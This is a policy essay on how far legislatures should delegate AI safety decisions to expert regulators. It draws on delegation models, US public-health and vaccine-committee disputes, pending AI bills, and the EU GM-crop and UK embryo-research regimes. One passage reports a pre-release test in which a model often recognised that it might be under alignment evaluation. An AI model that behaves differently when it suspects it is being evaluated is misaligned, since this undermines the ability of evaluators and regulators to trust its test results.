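Suppose a legislature must decide how many weeks of testing an AI model needs before release. The right number depends on how dangerous the next models are, which nobody in the legislature knows when it passes the law. Let *p* be how far the law departs from the legislature's best guess, and let *ω* be the effect of the unknown conditions, which is zero on average. The result, in weeks too many or too few, is

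result = *p* + *ω*

The legislature's loss is the square of the result, so an error of four weeks is four times as bad as an error of two. If it decides alone, its expected loss is

E[(*p* + *ω*)²] = *p*² + Var(*ω*)

It can do no better than follow its best guess (*p* = 0), which leaves a loss equal to the variance of the unknown conditions.

A regulator can observe *ω* before acting. But suppose it is more cautious than the legislature and wants *d* more weeks of testing. It sets *p* = *d* − *ω*, the result is always *d*, and the legislature's loss is *d*². Delegation is therefore better for the legislature when

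*d*² < Var(*ω*)

With a variance of 9 and a distance of 2, legislators' loss is 4 if they delegate and 9 if they decide alone. Public conflict can change this comparison in two ways. Opponents may persuade legislators that the regulator serves the other side, which increases the distance they perceive. Conflict also makes any decision more likely to anger voters, so legislators gain more by letting somebody else make it. If *b* is the value of avoiding blame, their loss from delegating is *d*² − *b*.

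| Situation | Cost of deciding alone | Cost of delegating | Better choice for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little conflict, distance 2 | 9 | 4 | Delegate |
| Conflict raises perceived distance to 4 | 9 | 16 | Decide alone |
| Delegating also avoids blame worth 8 | 9 | 16 − 8 = 8 | Delegate |

Politicisation can therefore lead politicians to delegate either less or more. It led to more delegation during the euro crisis, when governments gave new powers to EU bodies. In the numerical example, avoiding blame has to be worth more than 7 to make up for the greater distance. That value could also be negative if voters despise politicians who hide behind experts. Nobody can measure these quantities in advance, so the model is more useful for identifying what to look for than for predicting what a particular legislature will do.

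Politicians act on the distance they perceive between their aims and the regulator's. If the regulator's aims haven't changed and the real distance is still 2, a legislature that takes the decision back raises its loss from 4 to 9.

Politicians can also keep the expert body and change its members. *Theories of Delegation*, a survey of delegation models, calls delegating to agents with similar goals the "ally principle". In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz find, as other modellers do, that the principle holds when agents can carry out policy without error. If agents make mistakes, a close ally may be a poor choice. Suppose a new regulator shares the legislature's aims exactly but misjudges conditions, with an error variance of 6. The legislature's loss is 6, which is less than if it decided alone (9) or kept a distrusted expert (16), but more than its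 loss of 4 with an expert whose real distance is 2.

### Officials who fear voters

Politicians' interests may differ from the public's. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole compare accountable officials ("politicians") with unaccountable ones ("judges"). A regulator whom voters cannot remove counts as a judge.

In one model, an official knows better than the public which action is best, but voters cannot tell directly whether the official shares their interests. Elections help them remove officials who don't. But an official who does share the public's interests may still take a popular action that they know is wrong in order to stay in office.

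Let *G* be the satisfaction an official gets in one term from doing what he or she thinks right, *R* the value of holding office for a term, and *δ* the weight the official gives to the next term. Doing the right but unpopular thing brings *G* now and defeat at the election. Doing the popular thing sacrifices *G* now but brings both *G* and *R* next term. The official therefore panders if

*δ*(*G* + *R*) > *G*

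With *G* = 4, *R* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, the left side is 5.4 and the official panders. If office were worth nothing in itself, the left side would be 3.6 and the official would do the right thing.

Maskin and Tirole find that unaccountable officials have the greatest advantage when the public knows little about the right action, learning about it is costly, and it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was right. Testing whether AI can help people make biological weapons fits all three conditions. *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?* (Maskin 2010) quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that private citizens put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. This is reasonable, since a single voter who studied the subject for months would hardly affect the outcome.

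In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2023) describe the general problem: even fully rational voters, if they are imperfectly informed, sometimes reward a bad decision, and stronger accountability then makes officials serve them worse. An official may win more votes by withdrawing a safe model after a frightening news story than by waiting for the test results. Maskin and Tirole add that accountable officials may give too little weight to minorities, such as disabled users who depend on that model.

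The argument for independence doesn't justify giving experts every decision, because voters can't remove an unaccountable regulator that has the wrong aims. How much risk to accept is also partly a value choice, so the case for independence is stronger for test results than for the decisions based on them.

### Public health powers after COVID-19

American states had long allowed health officials to issue orders during disease outbreaks. In 2020 officials used these powers to close businesses and schools for months, and decisions that most people had never noticed were fought over politically every day. In September 2021 Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states with laws permanently weakening public health powers (*Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*). By March 2023 the *Washington Post* put the number at 30 or more, nearly all with Republican-led legislatures.

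In Ohio the dispute was between a Republican legislature and a Republican governor, Mike DeWine. Legislators passed a bill that let them cancel the state health department's orders and end a state of emergency after 30 days. An emergency would expire after 90 days unless legislators extended it. The bill also narrowed local health boards' power to quarantine people and close premises. DeWine vetoed it, but the legislature overrode the veto in March 2021.

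Other states moved decisions to local politicians. Idaho let elected county commissioners veto countywide health orders. Kansas and Tennessee gave school boards, rather than health officials, the power to close schools.

Legislators had a reasonable claim to some of these decisions. Closing a school for half a year means weighing infections against lost education and parents' jobs, and a health official who makes that choice alone for months is close to legislating. An expiry date forces elected politicians to take responsibility for the choice.

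Quarantining people exposed to measles is a different kind of decision, because it depends mostly on how the disease spreads and must be made within days. Several of the new laws did not separate the two kinds. They also apply to future diseases, about which legislators in 2021 could know almost nothing. In the delegation model's terms, the legislators used one pandemic to judge their distance from the experts, then gave up the experts' knowledge for the next one, when the variance may be larger.

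These laws most clearly affect who may act and how fast. It is much harder to estimate how many people have become ill because of them, because most of the laws came after the strictest closures, and the states that passed them also differed from other states in vaccination and income.

### The vaccine committee

In June 2025, without changing any law, the federal government took control of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of experts that advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. The committee's advice has unusual weight because most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC adopts the recommendations. Its votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

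The health secretary, who is unelected but serves at the pleasure of the elected president, appoints the committee's members. On 9 June the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and said that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines.

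In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, and the CDC accepted the change. Quiet decisions by state health boards had kept that vaccine from becoming controversial on its own, but they did not protect it from a later conflict over vaccines in general. In January 2026, without a committee vote, the CDC also shortened the list of vaccines it recommended for all children.

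Medical groups including the American Academy of Pediatrics sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended most of the new appointments and the committee's votes, finding that the government had probably broken the rules on how such committees are formed. The Academy published its own vaccine schedule. Several Democratic-led states formed regional alliances to issue vaccine advice, so a family's official source of that advice began to depend on who governed its state.

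Kennedy's decision fits the ally principle better than it fits a simple choice between delegating and deciding alone. He kept a committee whose recommendations had legal effects and filled it with people closer to his own views. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern, but he could have dealt with them by removing only the members who had them. Replacing everybody at once also removed the experience that made the committee's advice worth following. An AI testing body whose members have no legal protection from dismissal could change in the same way within days, while keeping its statute, name and powers.

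### Approval without a law

No federal statute lets the US government license AI models, but by the summer of 2026 the White House was deciding when some of them could be released. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in August in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited a launch to a few trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" to release GPT-5.6 broadly.

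Third Way's *Check Before Launch* objects that approval may depend on a developer's relations with the White House. The administration imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and later lifted them without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Third Way judges to have had similar capabilities, was treated very differently. The two cases don't prove favouritism, because officials may have had evidence they could not publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether favouritism played a part. A company that loses such a decision also has no stated standard to meet next time.

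The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, added voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

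An auditor can find problems that a company's own staff have missed or ignored. But each company hires its own auditor, and no law requires it to act on the findings. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

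### Who would decide under the bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace this arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would instead write a prohibition into law.

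| Measure | Who sets the requirements | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Introduced on 3 December |
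| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Would depend on how officials apply the ban | Congress, by prohibition | Not passed |
| White House Accord | Companies and the White House | Auditors whom companies hire | Nobody, under the accord itself | Signed; first deadline 31 December |

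The FRONTIER Act changed most during the year. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version. That version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it. Dropping the limit on states may have strengthened the bill's protections overall but made it harder to pass.

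The July bill also put tight controls on emergency orders. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. A developer that broke one would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ended informal vetoes of that kind.

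The same bill set up its regulator carelessly. It relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules within 180 days, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that only one line, in the definitions, establishes the post. An official with many duties and no guaranteed staff would have to depend on the companies for most technical answers.

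The SAFE AI Act would give government experts the most direct role, working inside AI companies and testing models before both internal use and public release. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy says that companies should show "they've done their homework" and that the bill leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, so a politician would have emergency powers before the experts were fully in place.

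Even the expert-led versions give the president influence over the decision to block a model, because the Commerce Secretary is a member of the cabinet. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave agencies less discretion in major postwar laws when the president belonged to the other party. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, which suggests that Democrats would be reluctant to give his Commerce Department more power.

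Democrats may be proposing delegation anyway for two reasons. First, legislators know so little about future AI models (a large variance, in the delegation model) that deciding everything themselves would risk serious mistakes. Second, refusing to delegate no longer keeps decisions away from Trump's officials, who already hold up releases without published criteria. A statute with standards, deadlines and court review could reduce their discretion, even while giving them formal powers they now lack.

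Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None is close to becoming law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### A ban and a licence

A licensing requirement and a ban can both keep a model off the market, but with licensing, the legislature requires approval and experts decide case by case which models get it. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. If a new safeguard worked, the regulator could approve a model that it would have refused a year earlier.

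Under a statutory ban, the legislature has already made the decision. Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A company could not win an exemption by persuading or capturing a regulator, and a minister could not quietly stop enforcing the ban without breaking the law. But if the statute's definitions proved wrong, Congress would have to amend it. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the definitions would criminalise AI already in use (*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

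Whether the loss of flexibility matters depends on the reason for the ban. In the delegation model, knowing the conditions is valuable because the best policy varies with them. But if people think that no test could make superintelligence acceptable, a regulator's report on a particular system would not change their view, and they lose no useful expertise under a ban. Those who expect good safeguards within a few years should prefer a licence. Even a ban requires experts to determine whether a given system has one of the listed traits.

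The choice is clearest for AI that builds better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on it would be a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act could achieve nearly the same result without an explicit ban. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. CAISI could relax the limit the year after imposing it. Supporters of a statutory ban would see this as a weakness of the Act, since a White House that wanted faster progress could press CAISI to do so.

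### What happened to the renamed institutes

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many people working on AI safety saw the new names as a retreat. The record since then is more mixed and varies across mandate, powers, access and staff.

Both mandates became narrower. The British government said its institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as an end to regulation and censorship imposed in the name of national security. CAISI kept its work on cyber and biological risks and assessed more foreign models, especially Chinese ones. The changes were a real loss for people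 who cared most about discrimination, but the work closest to frontier safety largely survived.

Neither body lost legal powers when it was renamed, because neither had any power to block a model. But a few months earlier, on his first day in office in January 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the US government. CAISI continued to rely on voluntary agreements.

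CAISI gained access to more companies' models. Tokenfeed's *The government would like to see the frontier models now* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review models before release, and that CAISI had carried out 40 such reviews since it began working with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator*, by the blogger stephenvantran (2026), adds that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements to match Trump's AI Action Plan. The wider participation suggests that developers found cooperation worthwhile once the White House was holding up releases, though it doesn't show that each test became deeper.

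The British institute also kept its access. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the institute's pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The institute would have had little reason to measure this if it had given up on safety in favour of ordinary computer security.

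The American record is weaker on money and staff. Congress allowed the original institute at most $10 million in the 2024 budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's capacity insufficient for extreme AI risks. It estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. After its renaming, the British institute advertised more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding.

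Some legislators want to give CAISI a permanent basis in statute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a June draft that would do this and have CAISI develop standards and voluntary guidance. The legal research group LawAI reports that the draft would also authorise $100 million a year, put CAISI in charge of outside auditing, and move it out of the standards agency that houses it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A competing text from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST.

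Under the June draft, abolishing CAISI would take an act of Congress, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. A secretary who disliked the centre's findings could look for a more agreeable director, as Kennedy looked for a more agreeable vaccine committee.

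## Two biotechnology disputes that ended differently

Some expert regulators keep their powers through decades of moral controversy. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed research on human embryos since 1991, although some people believe such research kills human beings. The EU also gave scientists a large role in decisions about genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes are altered in a laboratory so that, for example, they survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. But the EU's national governments have almost never agreed on an application.

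### How the EU decides on a crop

A company that wants to sell a GM crop applies to a national authority, which passes the application to EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. EFSA assesses whether the crop is safe for people and animals and, if farmers would grow it in the EU, for the environment. If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision and governments vote on it under the procedure that later deadlocked over glyphosate. They vote first in a committee and then in the appeal committee, which has replaced the Council of ministers at this stage. If neither vote produces a qualified majority, the decision returns to the Commission.

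Approvals had stopped in 1998, before EFSA existed. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter labelling and tracing rules for GM products. The five countries had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority, according to the voting weights listed in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015).

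In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's halt on approvals. By the time a WTO panel ruled in 2006, the EU had passed new legislation, and the Commission had ended the halt by approving a sweetcorn called Bt-11 in May 2004. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six member states had banned crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

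Governments were no closer to agreeing. Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* (2003) reports the committee vote on Bt-11, which some regarded as the first test of the new rules. Six countries voted in favour, six voted against and three abstained. The six in favour had 33 votes between them and needed 62.

Smart and colleagues collected the results of later votes, up to early 2015. Governments reached a qualified majority in one of 61 committee ballots and in none of the 57 ballots at the higher level. The Commission could still approve crops by itself, and by 2015 the EU allowed 61 GM crops for import and processing. It allowed only one for cultivation, compared with 115 in the United States. Expert regulation therefore stalled far more for cultivation than for imports.

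A vote in February 2014 on growing maize 1507, which produces its own insecticide, is an extreme case of deadlock. Rappler's *EU allows cultivation new US genetically modified corn* reports 19 governments against and five in favour. Adding up the voting weights gives the full result:

| Position | Countries | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 19 | 210 |
| In favour | 5 | 77 |
| Abstained | 4 | 65 |
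| Needed to approve or reject | – | 260 |

Germany had 29 of the abstaining votes, and the opponents could not have reached 260 without them. Under the rules of the time, the Commission had to authorise a crop that two-thirds of governments opposed. It did not, although the company had applied in 2001 and an EU court had ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Governments voted again in 2017. FarmingUK reports that 30 per cent were in favour, 47 per cent were against and 23 per cent abstained. According to DW, the result counted as "no opinion".

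### Opting out, and a new category of plants

Jean-Claude Juncker became the Commission's president in 2014 with a promise to review this system. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* traces the promise to the Commission's obligation to approve crops that governments could not agree on. A law of April 2015 let each country ban cultivation of an approved crop on its territory, for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Supporters hoped governments would stop blocking approval of crops they could ban at home.

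Seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory that year, including the Netherlands, which had voted for every application that reached the higher level. Smart and colleagues doubted that opting out would end the deadlock, and the 2017 vote on maize 1507 supports their view. The European Parliament also kept up its opposition. *Thirty-six objections and counting*, published by Greens/EFA, a party group that opposes GM crops, counts 36 parliamentary objections to authorisations, none of which bound the Commission.

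The EU has made more progress with new genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can precisely change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. In June 2026 the Parliament adopted a law that divides them into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law treats them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. NGT-2 plants, which have larger changes, still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules.

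The Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate a herbicide or produce an insecticide cannot count as NGT-1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, say that disputes over patents and organic farming remain, and that the EU still has no similar route for gene-edited farm animals. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

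The new law keeps the deadlocked voting procedure but exempts some plants from it. Legislators debated once which kinds of change are acceptable, and officials will only have to check whether a particular plant qualifies. Britain divided the work similarly for embryo research in 1990.

### How Britain settled on 14 days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. IVF often leaves embryos that no patient will use, and scientists wanted to study them. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, British attitudes to IVF became more critical after the initial excitement. Some people rejected all embryo research, while others wanted to allow it for as long as technically possible.

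In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing body and a limit on embryo research of 14 days after fertilisation. Around then the embryo loses the ability to split into twins, and the primitive streak appears, an early structure from which the body begins to take shape. Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." Three of the committee's 16 members opposed any research on embryos.

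In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have outlawed embryo research. Opponents stopped the bill only by using up the time for debate. The government then took five years to produce its own bill. During that time, scientists and patients campaigned for research, and two medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme.

The government's bill offered members a choice between a clause that banned embryo research and one that permitted it on embryos up to 14 days old. The parties let members vote according to conscience. A few days before the Commons vote in April 1990, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. Members voted 364 to 193 to permit research.

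*Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days. The limit applied sooner if the primitive streak appeared before then. The Act also listed the purposes for which scientists could use embryos. It left the HFEA to inspect clinics and judge whether each project deserved a licence.

This division proved useful when CRISPR arrived. In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan asked the HFEA for permission to edit genes in human embryos. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* explains that the Act already covered such research and prohibited placing the embryos in a womb. The HFEA therefore had to decide only whether the experiment was worth doing and needed human embryos, not whether Britain should accept gene-edited babies.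 It granted the licence in early 2016.

Members of Parliament kept the larger moral choices for themselves. In 2001 they added stem cell research to the permitted purposes of embryo research. In 2008 they rejected a ban on embryos that combine human and animal material, by 336 votes to 176. In 2015 they voted 382 to 128 to allow a treatment that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent an inherited disease, and left the HFEA to approve each case. The government announced a plan to abolish the HFEA in 2010, as part of a cut in public bodies, but dropped it in 2013.

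### A limit that scientists can now reach

For its first 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016 two teams, one British and one American, came close to the limit and ended their experiments. The British settlement had lasted until then partly because its main restriction had not stopped any research.

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting scientists apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Research in this period could help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. Parliament would also have to change the reference to the primitive streak, because a limit of "28 days or the primitive streak" would still end most experiments at about 14 days. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief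 executive, said in its announcement that the decision was a matter for Parliament.

Both sides claim public support. The campaign group Right To Life UK says that responses to an HFEA consultation showed overwhelming opposition to changes such as removing the 14-day limit. Progress Educational Trust's *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research* reports that many participants in a public dialogue favoured some extension. Neither result measures national opinion, because campaigners can encourage their supporters to answer a consultation, and dialogue participants may change their views after spending hours hearing about the research.

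The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, has been reviewing the rule with the help of a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people, and planned to report in autumn 2026. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the government said it had no time to reform the Act in the current session, and the Conservative spokesman said the embryo's special legal status still had cross-party support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

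The delay is bad for patients as well as scientists. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for members, the HFEA complains that the way it regulates hasn't changed since 1990, although 73 per cent of treatment is now privately funded and some clinics operate largely online. It cannot fine a clinic, so it may have to choose between a mild response and suspending a licence, which would disrupt patients' treatment. The current rules also don't cover embryo models grown from stem cells. Parliament has been careful not to reopen a moral compromise. This has helped the rules last, but it has also left the regulator with outdated ordinary powers that fit current risks less well.

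### The United States: no federal money and no federal regulator

American experts proposed the 14-day limit before British ones did. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* describes how a federal Ethics Advisory Board consulted widely and in 1979 cautiously supported embryo research, provided that no embryo was kept longer than 14 days. Federal rules required the board to review IVF research before the government could pay for it, but the government let the board lapse in 1980, so no project could get the required review.

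Congress removed the review requirement in 1993, and a federal panel endorsed the 14-day limit again in 1994. Republicans won control of Congress that November. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to a budget law. The amendment prohibits federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed it in later budgets.

The funding ban does not apply to private research. Some states prohibit embryo research, but no federal agency licenses it and no federal law imposes a 14-day limit. American scientists often observe the limit anyway. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that in 2016 both teams stopped out of respect for an international norm, and that the law also required the British team to stop. The norm was enough in that case, but a private American laboratory that ignored it might not have broken any law.

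Opponents of embryo research in the United States kept public money out of it, and supporters kept private research legal. The two sides did not have to agree on how long scientists may keep an embryo.

### Why the outcomes differed

IVF gives some couples a child, while European shoppers saw little benefit from a soya bean that was cheaper to grow. Visible benefits probably help explain why Parliament hasn't repealed the 1990 Act, since about one in 32 British births now results from IVF. They are a less convincing explanation for why the Act was adopted. British clinics treated just over 6,000 IVF patients in 1991, according to the HFEA, and the birth rate was only 8 per cent per fresh embryo transferred. American couples also had access to IVF, but the United States never created a comparable regulator.

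Food scandals fit the timing of the European dispute, but not Britain's votes. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. American GM soya reached Europe later that year. Yet Britain, the centre of the scandal, voted for GM crops in at least 80 per cent of the committee ballots that Smart and colleagues studied. The HFEA also kept its powers in those years, so BSE seems to have damaged trust in food officials more than trust in expert regulators generally. Distrust may have faded a little, since the odds that a government would vote in favour in the higher-level ballots rose by about 14 per cent a year, though never enough to produce a majority.

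The order of the decisions better explains why individual embryo licences caused so little trouble. Before the HFEA received its first application, Parliament had already decided how long scientists may keep an embryo, which is largely a question of values. The HFEA then had to judge whether a particular experiment needed embryos, which is largely a technical question. In terms of the delegation model, this left less room for the regulator's aims to differ from the legislature's.

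EU legislators asked EFSA whether crops were safe, but many people objected to GM crops for other reasons, such as the power of seed companies or a preference for traditional farming. Governments could express those objections only by voting on one crop after another. The voting data support this account. Smart and colleagues predicted higher-level votes with a statistical model based only on which country was voting, and its pseudo-R² was 0.44 (higher values mean a better fit). Adding the type of plant, its new trait, its intended use and the company's home region raised this only to 0.47, so governments were evidently not deciding each case on the properties of the crop.

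Governments may not have been voting on values alone, however. Smart and colleagues cite research by Mühlböck and Tosun that links the votes to public fear of GM organisms, the importance of farming and organic agriculture in each country, and the party family of the responsible minister. The 2017 deadlock also doesn't fit the explanation well, because the opt-out law had already given governments a separate way to act on their objections. Perhaps the law came too late, after each country had become used to its position.

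The American case shows that experts cannot settle a value question for a legislature. A federal board had proposed the same limit five years before Warnock, after similar public consultation, but Congress never enacted it. Party politics probably explains why Britain adopted the limit and the United States did not. In Britain, members of the main parties voted on both sides in 1990, so supporting research did not mark anyone as Labour or Conservative. In the United States, embryo research became part of the dispute over abortion, which increasingly divided the parties. Britain's free vote may have resulted from the lack of a party divide as much as it caused the outcome, because party leaders are more willing to allow a free vote when their own supporters disagree.

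Britain also had fewer people who could block a settlement. A majority in the Commons was almost enough, because the Lords can usually only delay a bill. American supporters of stem cell funding needed both houses of Congress and the president, and George W. Bush vetoed bills to expand it in 2006 and 2007. EU governments needed a large qualified majority to approve a crop. On average only about 44 per cent of them voted in favour, so many applications would have failed under a simple majority too, and the high threshold only partly explains the European deadlock.

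Whether a legislature can settle a moral question seems to depend mostly on how many actors can block a decision and where the parties stand. The order of decisions matters more afterwards, when the regulator starts to handle cases. But three cases cannot establish this. Britain in 1990 had almost every advantage, including conscience votes, few blockers and a clear limit, so nobody can tell which ones were necessary. Food and medicine also differ in ways unrelated to institutions, since people choose IVF but may eat GM ingredients without knowing it. And a comparison that starts with a famous success and a famous failure leaves out countries where parliament set a moral limit early and the compromise still collapsed.

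### What AI safety regulation has in common with them

AI safety regulation resembles the GM crop dispute in that many public objections concern things the experts don't test. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps somebody make a pathogen, but that test doesn't measure the model's effect on jobs, electricity prices or the power of large companies. People who have no other way to contest those effects may contest the safety approval instead. Most of the leading AI developers are also foreign to Europeans, as many of the seed companies were. The EU's AI Act avoids one source of deadlock, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models and national governments do not vote on each model.

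Like IVF, AI has benefits that its users can see for themselves. Scientists have a practical reason to accept a regulator when the alternative might be a ban, as British embryologists did after the vote on Powell's bill. AI companies would have a similar reason if they thought Congress might pass the proposed ban on superintelligence.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the 14th day. An inspector can count days, and can measure the computing power used to train a model, but computing power is a poor guide to what the model can do. People also had 25 years to get used to the British limit before it obstructed anyone's research. A limit on AI capabilities might stop commercially valuable work within months of its adoption, when the companies affected would still have strong reasons to fight it.

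In American AI policy, as in the dispute over embryos, opponents can block a federal law at many points, and a technical question may become attached to an older dispute between the parties. The American compromise over embryos was to withhold federal money, which can slow a field that depends on public grants. It would be of little use for AI because private investors pay for most frontier models.

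## What happens to safety rules when attention fades

A company that opposed a safety rule can keep asking for changes after it passes. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that legislators weaken the rule, and the years are independent, the rule has only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years intact (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Making a rule last is therefore a different problem from passing it. Newspapers cover the vote on a law, but few readers follow what comes next. Committees write the technical standards, officials publish guidance, finance ministries set the regulator's budget, and the regulator decides which cases to open. By then mainly the affected companies are watching, which is when quiet politics favours them.

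### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem such as pollution rises and falls in five stages. At first, only specialists care about the problem. Then an alarming event brings it to public attention, and people want it solved quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

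Downs expected this cycle when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves and a powerful group benefits from the arrangements that cause it. Both conditions have held for frontier AI risk so far. In the United States, governments have tended to create and reorganise agencies at the peak of public concern or just after, so a new regulator does most of its work once that concern has passed.

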